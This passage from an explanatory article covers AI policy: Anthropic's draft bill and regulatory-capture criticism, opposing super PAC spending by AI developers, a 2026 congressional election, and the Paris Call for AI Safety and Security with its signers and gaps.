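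UA.News cites a reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate about AI is public. This is a better defense of Amodei's essay than of the draft bill, which Anthropic had circulated privately.

A speed limit might well help Anthropic, since a leading company keeps its lead if everyone slows down equally. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the details, but the limit could still protect the public.

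### Paying for opposite sides

Developers and their backers have also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in initial commitments. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The group favors one national set of AI rules over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. Meta started its own super PACs to support state politicians who favor AI development.

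Anthropic funded the other side. In February 2026, it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

This spending resembles the two-firm game. If each side spends $20 million and the advertisements cancel out, both have lost $20 million and the election is unchanged. But neither side can safely stop, because only the other side's advertisements would then run. The spending may also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. Brockman helped write OpenAI's November call for shared limits after helping to fund a group that had campaigned against a supporter of state safety rules. Those positions are compatible if he wants federal limits, but a suspicious competitor could easily doubt that.

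Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump could still veto a strict bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, so they would need a cross-bloc coalition in Congress too. Amodei's proposals would not be an obvious basis for one. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) writes that they have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

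### The Paris Call

France tried to bring governments and companies into the same agreement. On November 9, President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers that signed it promised to disclose their models' known risks, have a way to shut the models down, and let qualified outsiders evaluate them. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that signers will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and improve early warnings of serious incidents. Governments plan to set up secure channels for whistleblowers.

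dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signers. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part, but their countries were not on the list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

The two companies absent from the Paris Call had both signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they don't object to every voluntary promise. Microsoft had stayed out of the accord but joined the Paris Call. Developers can evidently choose the agreement they like best, which makes it hard for any one agreement to cover the whole industry.

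Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement included no timetable and no penalties. The Paris Call also contains no limit on speed that takes effect once enough competitors join, so it does nothing to reassure a company that fears being the only one to slow down. It may be most useful for detecting violations of a future agreement, which competitors would notice more easily if companies reported incidents promptly and published their test results in the same format. Google and Meta, two of the companies that the others would most need to watch, can still join but have not yet promised to report through it.
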